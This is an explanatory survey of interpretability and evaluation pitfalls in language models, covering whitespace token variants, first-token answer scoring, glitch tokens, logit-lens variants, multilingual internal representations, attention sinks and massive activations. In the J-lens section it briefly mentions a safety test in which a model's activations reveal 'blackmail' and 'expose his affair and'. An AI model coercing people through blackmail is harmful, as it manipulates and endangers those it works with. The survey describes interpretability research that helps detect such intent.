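Many differences between logged tokens come from whitespace variants, such as "February" and " February", which have separate IDs. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) encountered these variants in a simple editing task. They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common words, and told models to replace only the bracketed words. Eleven open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters, made more than 11,000 replacements.

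Ayoobi and colleagues sorted the results into successful replacements, unchanged words with the same token IDs, and unchanged words with different token IDs. They call the last group "phantom edits". These occurred in every model family and did not reliably become rarer in larger models. For Gemma3-4B, they counted the tokens in each phantom edit before and after. The number stayed the same in about 78% of cases, rose in 19.7% and fell in 2.3%. In 72.2% of cases, a single token replaced another, which they attribute mainly to whitespace variants. In one case where the number rose, "HIV" became "H" and "IV". Decreases are rare partly because a tokeniser already represents most common words as one token, which leaves little to merge.

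Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat a change of token ID as a real edit and "believe" they have replaced the word. The record does not establish this, because a model that copied the word using a different token would produce the same record. Most of these cases differ from retokenisation, because "February" and " February" are different strings and match only if the comparison ignores spaces. The brackets may explain some of these cases, because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it, while the same word in ordinary text does.

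Phantom edits fell to roughly 0–5% of results when Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the token IDs that had appeared in them, and most models also copied fewer words with their original token IDs. They take this as evidence that the models could replace the words all along. But blocking a word's tokens also makes the word harder to copy, so replacements would increase regardless of why the models had failed to replace the words before.

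### Scoring answers by their first token

Whitespace variants have a larger practical effect in multiple-choice tests. A common scoring method is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and count whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer.

The scorer must choose whether to look up each letter with or without a leading space. In Llama 3.1, "D" has ID 35 and " D" has ID 423. If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, the scorer looks up "D", but the trailing space causes the boundary problem described earlier. If the prompt ends at the colon, the scorer looks up " D", which is the token the tokeniser would produce for the full text.

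*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2025) compared the two methods in 15 open models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant in 13 of them. The table gives three of the results.

| Model | Accuracy with "D" | Accuracy with " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
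| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The choice of token determines whether the large Llama or the large Qwen model ranks first. It also affects calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match its accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average calibration error fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points. Accuracy gains on five other tests varied widely, with the largest being 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes that gain to the HellaSwag test, but its detailed results show it on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

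Numbering the options 1 to 4 provides a control. Llama 3.1 encodes the space and the digit as separate tokens, so both methods produce the same tokens, and both gave an accuracy of 62.21%. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to about half a point and was no longer significant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring the letter together with its space, which matches how answers appear in training data.

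Even when the scorer reads the right token, its result may differ from the answer the model would write. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, but the scorer still picks the most probable of the four answer letters, even if all four have low probabilities. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token scores with written answers in six chat models from 2023. On 414 opinion-survey questions, the two methods disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On MMLU, they disagreed in 51.4% of cases for the same model, and its accuracy was 41.0% from written answers and 34.9% from first tokens. Mixtral had the lowest disagreement of the six, at 9.0%.

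The format of the prompt also influenced the first token. When Wang and colleagues included an example with made-up options that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C for Llama-2-70B-Chat on about 85% of the survey questions, while the written answers were spread more evenly. Refusals explain part of the disagreement, and many of the survey questions were about sensitive subjects. Llama-2-7B-Chat also declined to answer every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its first-token score there was for answers it never gave.

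*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more stable than first-token scores when the prompt changed. The two measures were about equally stable only for Mistral, the one tested model in which they usually agreed. These error rates are specific to older models, but first-token scoring fails the same way for any model that starts its reply with something other than the answer. Researchers who use first-token scores can check a sample of written replies and record the total probability of the answer letters to see whether the model was likely to write one.

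### Under-trained tokens

Some strange readings come from the vocabulary. Developers often train the tokeniser and the model on different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that the model rarely or never saw in training. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-2's vocabulary. These are commonly called glitch tokens, though Land and Bartolo (2024) call them under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

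Training adjusts a token's row in the embedding table mainly when the token appears in the input, so the row of an unseen token stays near its small starting values or, in many models, shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo use the length of this row vector to find tokens that may be under-trained. The length is less informative in models that use the same table for input and output, so for those they measure how close each vector is to the average of known unused entries. They then take the 2% of tokens that look least trained and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%.

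The test typically confirmed 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates. Models that share a tokeniser can give different results. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo checked their measures on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, and found that the measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in that data.

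High surprisal at an under-trained token may reflect missing training data rather than the surrounding text. The activations there also start from a vector that carries little information about the string. A researcher looking for unusual positions in a large log is likely to find these tokens, and should check them against a list of the model's under-trained tokens before interpreting them.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In the paper's own tests, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's counted as glitch tokens. These rates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because a token counted as a glitch unless the model could repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Many well-trained tokens can fail the spelling and counting tests, so the higher rates are not evidence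 that vocabularies have become worse.

Tang and colleagues also built a repair for glitch tokens that leaves the model unchanged. It searches for other tokens that spell the same string and substitutes the sequence that works best in tests. Across ten models, it repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens. A server with this repair deliberately feeds the model non-canonical tokens, so re-encoding its stored text with the ordinary tokeniser would give the wrong input wherever a substitution had occurred.

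### Why logs don't identify causes

If words split into three tokens have higher surprisal in a log than single-token words, the split may be the cause. But BPE gives single tokens to frequent strings, so the split words are also rarer and harder to predict. Matching words by frequency would help, though they would still occur in different contexts. The log also contains only the replies the model sampled, not what would have followed other tokens.

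In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, described a game about building forts. A log of this reply could not show whether the cause was a poorly trained token or a gap in the model's knowledge. When Tang and colleagues substituted other tokens for the same string, the model described the icon library, so it did have the relevant knowledge, but the original tokens had kept it out of the reply. Output probabilities alone can't show where the processing went wrong inside the model.

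## Reading activations as words with the logit lens and related methods

Researchers record a model's activations at intermediate layers to study how it works, but people can't directly interpret a vector of several thousand numbers. One family of methods uses parts of the model itself to turn such a vector into words.

### The logit lens

The output layer normally receives only the final vector at each position, but vectors from earlier layers have the same length, so it accepts those too. The logit lens, which the blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced in 2020, applies the output layer to them. For a residual stream vector h from any position and layer, the readout is

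p = softmax(U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives a full set of next-token probabilities for each position at each layer, of which researchers usually report only the top few.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) gives a typical example. The prompt lists French words with their Chinese translations and stops where the translation of "fleur" should come. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the top token is the correct Chinese word, "花", but in intermediate layers it is the English word "flower".

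Parts of the vector h that are nearly at right angles to the rows of U barely affect the lens's readout, because each score is a dot product with one of those rows. Later layers can still use those parts. Early layers are also hard to read. In the first half of Llama-2-70B's layers, the readout had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform random choice among the model's 32,000 tokens.

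The vocabulary also limits the lens, which can show only single tokens. Like the model's final output, the lens shows what comes next, not what the model has just read. If a model is about to write "blackmail" and its tokeniser splits the word after "black", the lens shows "black", which could also be the colour or the start of another word. The rest appears only at the next position, once "black" is part of the text.

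### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last one. The tuned lens, from 2023, drops this assumption and adds a learned correction for each layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

Researchers train the matrix A and the vector b so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

This objective makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output but less useful for finding the steps that lead to it. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. If an activation represented the English "flower" before the model produced "花", the training would reward a correction that turned "flower" into "花" and hid the English step.

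*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of its prompts required the model to identify Mars before giving the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input, so little of it came from the activation.

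### Patchscopes

Patchscopes (2024) uses the whole model to decode an activation. The researcher records the activation in one run, inserts it into a second prompt in place of a token's vector, and lets the model continue the text. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where X is the inserted vector. The output can be longer than one token, so the method can decode a three-token word in full.

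The result depends on how well the model handles the second prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods that produce free text can add details that were not in the activation.

### When split words become readable

Kaplan and colleagues used these methods to study detokenisation. They first tested whether Llama2-7B represents real words differently from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping tokens such as "ing" in their usual positions. A simple classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword by comparing its last-token activation with those of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32.

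The classifier might have been detecting common token sequences instead of whole words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the sequence is just as common but the word is incomplete. Accuracy was only 61%.

They then tried to recover the words themselves. They split words that have a single vocabulary entry, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and applied a modified logit lens at the last piece. This version used the input embedding matrix instead of the output matrix, because they wanted the current word and not the next one. A second test added typing errors, which also split the words. For words without a single vocabulary entry, which have no row in either matrix, they used Patchscopes. In each test the model also received the 100 tokens before the word. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B.

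| Words | Method | Best layers | Recovered there | Recovered in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | Modified logit lens | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typing error | Modified logit lens | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words with no single token | Patchscopes | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The best layer for reading a word depends on the method as well as the word. The table uses different readouts for naturally split and artificially split words, so it doesn't show that the model combines the pieces of naturally split words ten layers sooner. Patchscopes also places the vector at the model's input, which may work better for vectors from early layers.

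The repeat prompt did not recover the remaining 22.6% of the multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. The information could also be spread over several positions, or the repeat prompt could have failed on an unfamiliar vector.

Kaplan and colleagues identify two stages in the process. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends much more to the token before it than a single-token word does. That attention then falls by up to 90%. Next, the MLPs, which they call feed-forward layers, add a vector resembling the whole word. In the typing-error test, the added vector matched the correct word in at least one layer for 70% of words according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives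 85%. The match usually came a few layers before the word could be read from the residual stream itself.

To test whether these additions matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that read as the whole word, about 5% of the layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. Part of this drop is expected because the test uses the same lens to choose what to remove and to measure the result. Their test on capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. Llama2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. This fell to 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the outputs that read as the country's name. These outputs matter for the answer, but that doesn't show the MLPs work as a dictionary of words.

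The recovered vectors can also serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues added them to Llama2-7B after fitting maps to its embedding tables and briefly training two small corrections. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.9%, whereas it was 47.3% when the new entries started from the average of the embeddings of each word's pieces. On the added words alone, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.4%, even when either the new token or the original first piece counted as correct.

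### Losing the earlier tokens

If the last position comes to represent the whole word, information about the separate pieces may no longer be needed there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that such information is lost. In Kaplan and colleagues' summary, models "forget" the preceding tokens at the end of multi-token words and multi-word names, but keep that information when processing single-token words.

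The paper treats this loss as a sign that the model handles a token sequence as one item, and ranks sequences by a score. High-scoring sequences include "reticulum", "hydroxyl" and "INSURANCE", but also pieces of program code and mathematical markup, so a high score doesn't reliably identify a word.

The loss is consistent with the Patchscopes results, because a model that has kept only the identity of "unhappiness" can still write out its three tokens from that. But because of the loss, a researcher who looks for one of the word's earlier tokens at the last position may find nothing, even though the model has processed the word correctly.

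### Do multilingual models work through English?

The "flower" example suggests that a model trained mainly on English may use English internally when it reads and writes other languages. This is hard to test with single-token readouts, because languages differ in how many of their words are single tokens.

Wendler and colleagues studied three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt to measure the probability of the correct word and of its English equivalent at each layer.

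For the Chinese tests, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 words that are single tokens in Chinese and have single-token English translations. They translated them into French, German and Russian and dropped any word that shared a first token with its English equivalent. French "photographier" and English "photograph" can both begin with the token "photo", so a logit lens reading of "photo" would not reveal the language.

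In the repetition and gap-filling tests, only 55% of the remaining French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian had a single token. For words without one, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", these tokens include "f", "fl" and "flow", so the total can also include probability that belongs to "floor" or "fly".

In the Chinese translation and gap-filling tests, neither English nor Chinese had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it near the end. Translation into the other languages followed the same order. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, which happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and back. In Llama-2-70B, most of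 each intermediate vector pointed away from the output tokens of any language until about layer 70 of 80.

The word selection made the readout clearer but excluded the many French words that begin like their English equivalents. Only 56 French words remained after this filter and a check of the translations. The words were mostly nouns, and each prompt had one obvious answer, so the results provide little evidence about grammar or ordinary writing.

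The repetition test shows that the effects of language and tokenisation are hard to separate. When the models repeated a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English, whereas with French, German and Russian words, English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. Their test of Estonian counts against this. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers of the repetition test, much as Chinese did.

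In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied open-ended text rather than single answers. They had four models write 720 sentences each in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, an equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "in" rarely did in the Llama and Aya models.

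GPT-4o judged the matches, and its instructions allowed loose ones. In one worked example, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Schut and colleagues checked 100 judgements by hand, but the percentages depend on how close a match has to be.

English also has an advantage in any readout limited to single tokens. In Schut and colleagues' list of common words, English words averaged 1.2 to 1.4 tokens across the four tokenisers, while German words averaged 1.6 to 2.25. A concept equally close to both languages would therefore be easier to recognise in English. But splitting alone doesn't explain the Mandarin results. Mixtral's tokeniser averaged 3.5 tokens per Mandarin word in the list and Gemma's averaged 1.4, yet the two models had nearly the same rate of English readouts.

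Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards chosen topics by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. The researchers take this as evidence that the models choose topic words in a space centred on English rather than one shared equally by all languages. Another possibility is that models trained mostly on English produce cleaner vectors from English text.

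The intermediate form can also be the sounds of a non-English word spelled in Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to convert words from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", the sounds of the Malayalam word. Similar Latin-letter pieces appeared in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse models. Gurgurov and colleagues also cite work on Japanese models, whose intermediate representations alternate between Japanese and English depending on the target language.

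Tokenisation affects this comparison too. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the older Llama 2 for their example because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3's tokeniser splits them into bytes, which makes the lens output fragmentary. Latin letters can then look more prominent partly because they are easier to read.

They also found five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that influence which script the model writes in. Copying these heads' activations from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised Hindi made the model write in Devanagari every time, provided they repeated the change at each new token. The experiment doesn't show that the model has to pass through Latin letters first.

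English readouts are common for content words, and not only in Llama-2. On a multilingual prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found "opposite" and then "big" or "large" in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This evidence does not establish that models "think in English", because the lens can only output vocabulary entries, and a representation shared between languages can still appear as an English word.

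### Concepts with no single token

Gurnee and colleagues built a new readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the tuned lens's trained correction with a measured one. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to the activation would change the final vectors at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J, and the readout is

p = softmax(U · norm(J h))

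If J leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens. The averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In tests where the intermediate concept was known, the J-lens found it more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

The J-lens still has only one direction per vocabulary entry, so "prompt injection" appears as two tokens that the reader has to connect. In a safety test involving blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", the second probably from "extortion". On 126 prompts whose hidden intermediate concept had one to four tokens, the J-lens identified single-token concepts well but did much worse on longer ones. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

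To read whole words, Gurnee and colleagues made a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before w would appear. They recorded the activation at the end of each passage and averaged these to get μ_w. The template is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average over all the words, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common, and the first factor reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The closer an activation lies to t_w, the more it resembles those in which the model is about to write w.

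The template lens read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and its success rate stayed roughly constant as words got longer. It has some of the tuned lens's faults because it also learns from what the model is about to write. It sometimes showed the final answer too early, and a few irrelevant words appeared repeatedly in its results. At the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the word the model went on to write only 67% of the time. The lens can only find words on its list.

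An "oracle lens" removes the need for a list by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into templates. In the blackmail test, it produced "expose his affair and" from a single activation. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations after rescaling. It takes much more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two extra models.

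### Information a model contains and information it uses

A successful readout proves only that a decoder can recover certain information from an activation. To show that the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as expected.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" part of the activations with an equally strong "Rugby" part, the model answered "Rugby".

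They then split the vectors for many concepts into the part that the J-lens can express, typically only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Some connection between the J-lens part and the model's answers is expected, since J measures effects on the output.

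A lens can predict a model's output well without identifying the directions the model uses to compute it. The tuned lens matched Sonnet 4.5's next-token predictions best at every layer, and the J-lens matched them worst. But on questions that required an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens direction.

A model can have information even when the lens does not show the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the J-lens while the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" did not appear, but the model still answered with an adjective, "unacceptable".

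## The first token and chat-template tokens in activation data

In most transformers that researchers study, the activations at the first position are very different from those at later positions, whatever the text. An average over a prompt, or a comparison of two prompts, can therefore measure mainly the first token. Chat-template tokens raise a separate problem, because a vector recorded at the end of the template can represent something different from one recorded a few positions earlier, at the end of the user's message.

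### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks are positions that draw attention regardless of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt. To compare models, researchers use the sink rate, which is the percentage of heads whose average attention weight on the first position exceeds a threshold, often 0.3. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

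The same positions often have massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a number as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When they gave Llama-2-7B short sentences, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer qualified. The largest was about 2,000, which is roughly 10,000 times the median.

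Massive activations occur in the same few coordinates of the activation vector, but at different tokens in different models. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, they occur only at the first token. Llama-2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found them at words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, but found none in OLMo 2 7B.

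The values of massive activations carry little information about the input. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. When they set the activations to zero, the model could no longer predict text. They conclude that the model uses these values as constants. Some models depend on them less. In tests by Owen and colleagues, setting them to zero raised perplexity from 7.26 to about 18,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B.

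### How and why models produce them

Attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight on some token. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. For this head, the BOS token has the shortest value vector in the prompt, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

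In "Why do LLMs attend to the first token?", Barbero et al. argue that attention sinks limit mixing between positions. Over many layers and long texts, the weighted averaging in attention can make the vectors too similar to be useful. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector adds little to this mixing. They changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's activations. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. But Gemma was trained with a BOS token, so removing it could disturb the activations for other reasons.

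Barbero and colleagues avoided that problem by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varying the length of the training sequences. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the sequences got longer, as the mixing account predicts.

This account explains why a sink is useful, but not how the model produces one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one early layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token's vector more than the other tokens' vectors, and the MLP then makes it hundreds of times larger. The residual stream carries the result through the middle layers. From layer 7 on, the first token's vector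 points in almost the same direction for every input, even though Qwen3-4B has no BOS token and the first token is ordinary text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, derive a formula for the amplification in Llama-2-7B. For each coordinate k that has a massive activation, the MLP's output is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised input to the MLP, s is a direction that is nearly the same for all these coordinates, and λ_k is a constant of very large magnitude. If a token's vector lines up with s, all of its massive activations appear at once, in nearly fixed proportions. One or a few layers near the end of the model then cancel them by adding the same values with the opposite sign.

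Researchers still dispute the details of this mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assumption in earlier work from the same year holds for only a few models. It proposes that massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the MLP's input passes a threshold.

Massive activations affect attention through normalisation. Before each attention step, the model divides each position's activation vector by its overall size. If two coordinates are in the thousands and the rest are near 1, this shrinks the rest to nearly zero. The attention heads then receive nearly the same input from that position for every text, so they can learn to use it as a sink.

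Shi and colleagues treat attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Consistent with this, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump at about layer 2. But a model can have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. When Owen and colleagues replaced the normalisation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, while attention stayed concentrated, though less strongly. A researcher who finds no unusually long vectors should therefore still check the attention weights for a sink.

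### Separating the BOS token from the first position

In many models the BOS token always comes first, so ordinary prompts can't show whether the token or its position causes the attention sink. Barbero and colleagues separated the two by training additional small models on 30 billion tokens. One was trained without a BOS token, and another always had one at the first position.

| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss per token |
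|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS, then text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model can form a sink without a BOS token, but it depends on that token if training always included it. The rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 130 on average.

A model depends much less on the BOS token if some of its training sequences start without one. In another version, a BOS token marked the start of each document, but a training sequence could begin in the middle of a document. Removing the BOS token from the test input lowered this model's sink rate from 83.33% to 50.24% and barely changed its loss.

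In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested existing open models on 100 texts of 64 tokens. They swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16, and also ran the models with no BOS token. The table gives the percentage of heads whose average attention to a position exceeded 0.3.

| Model | BOS first: position 1 | BOS at 16: position 1 | BOS at 16: position 16 | No BOS: position 1 |
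|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

In all three models, the BOS token became a sink when placed in the middle of the text, where an ordinary token almost never did. In the two Llama models, an ordinary token in the first position was also a sink. Mistral's sink depends mainly on the BOS token.

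When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the encoding of a random later position, the sink rate did not fall substantially in any of five models, which suggests that the effect of the first position does not come from its positional encoding. Another possible cause is that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention passes on its own value vector without mixing in any others. They tested this by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The percentage of heads with a sink there rose from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral.

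They also gave the models texts made of one repeated token, in which every value vector is the same, so mixing them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they inserted one different token near the start, massive activations appeared at the positions before it and faded after it. The pattern held in three of the five models. This suggests that a doubled BOS token can create two sinks, because the second copy can mix only with an identical first one.

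Gemma models also depend on the BOS token. Owen and colleagues found that every Gemma model they tested had worse perplexity without it. Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when the token was present. Gemma 3 models had massive activations either way, but they were much smaller without the token. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether those Gemma 2 models have massive activations if only one of them has the tokeniser set to add the BOS token.

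### Averages and similarity scores

Researchers often represent a prompt by the average of its vectors. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens. At 19 positions the vectors have length 10 and point in random directions, and at the first position the vector has length 1,000. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so the 19 ordinary vectors add up to a length of about 10 × √19 = 43.6. Dividing by 20 gives the two parts of the average:

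- 1,000 / 20 = 50 along the sink direction
- 43.6 / 20 = 2.2 from all the other positions together

An unrelated prompt of the same length has the same 50 along the sink direction and a different 2.2 from its other tokens. The cosine similarity of the two averages is about

50² / (50² + 2.2²) = 0.998

so the prompts look almost identical. Without the first position, the similarity would be close to zero.

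Prompt length also changes the average. The sink contributes 1,000 / 20 = 50 to the average of a 20-token prompt, but only 1,000 / 200 = 5 to that of a 200-token prompt. This difference of 45 along the sink direction means that a classifier trained on such averages could learn to detect length instead of topic.

If the researcher scales every vector to length 1 before averaging, the sink contributes 0.05 and the other positions together contribute 0.22. The similarity of the two unrelated prompts then falls to about 0.05. Scaling doesn't help when the researcher compares the first positions themselves, because in the middle layers those vectors point in nearly the same direction for every input.

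Cosine similarity between averaged activations rises with text length even when the first position is left out, because ordinary activations also share a common direction. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each vector as a shared part plus random noise. Averaging n vectors preserves the shared part and shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n, so the averages of longer texts are more alike. If the noise and the shared part have equal magnitude, the expected similarity is about 0.5 between two single vectors and about 0.95 between two averages of 20 vectors. Subtracting the average of many texts removes most of the shared part, and comparing prompts of similar length avoids the remaining effect of length.

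### Attention maps

An attention map of a middle layer often shows one bright column at the first position and little else. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the BOS token, 10% on the subject of the sentence and 10% on everything else. If a researcher drops the first column and rescales the rest, the subject gets 50% of the remaining weight and is easy to see.

A head that puts 99% of its attention on the BOS token and 0.5% on the subject copies almost nothing from the subject. But if a researcher drops BOS from the attention map and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the subject's weight becomes 50%. The researcher should therefore report BOS's original share along with the rescaled map. Raw weights also exaggerate BOS's effect on the residual stream when its value vector is short. Multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value vector gives a better estimate of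 what the head adds.

Short prompts produce false attention sinks. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over three positions gives each one a weight of 0.33, which exceeds the usual threshold of 0.3.

### Training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs activations from a few features in a large dictionary. It is trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which a few huge values can dominate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, which they attribute to massive activations. An SAE can score well by reconstructing little more than that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions.

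If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share in the other directions ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the unexplained share in the other directions is about 33 times the reported figure.

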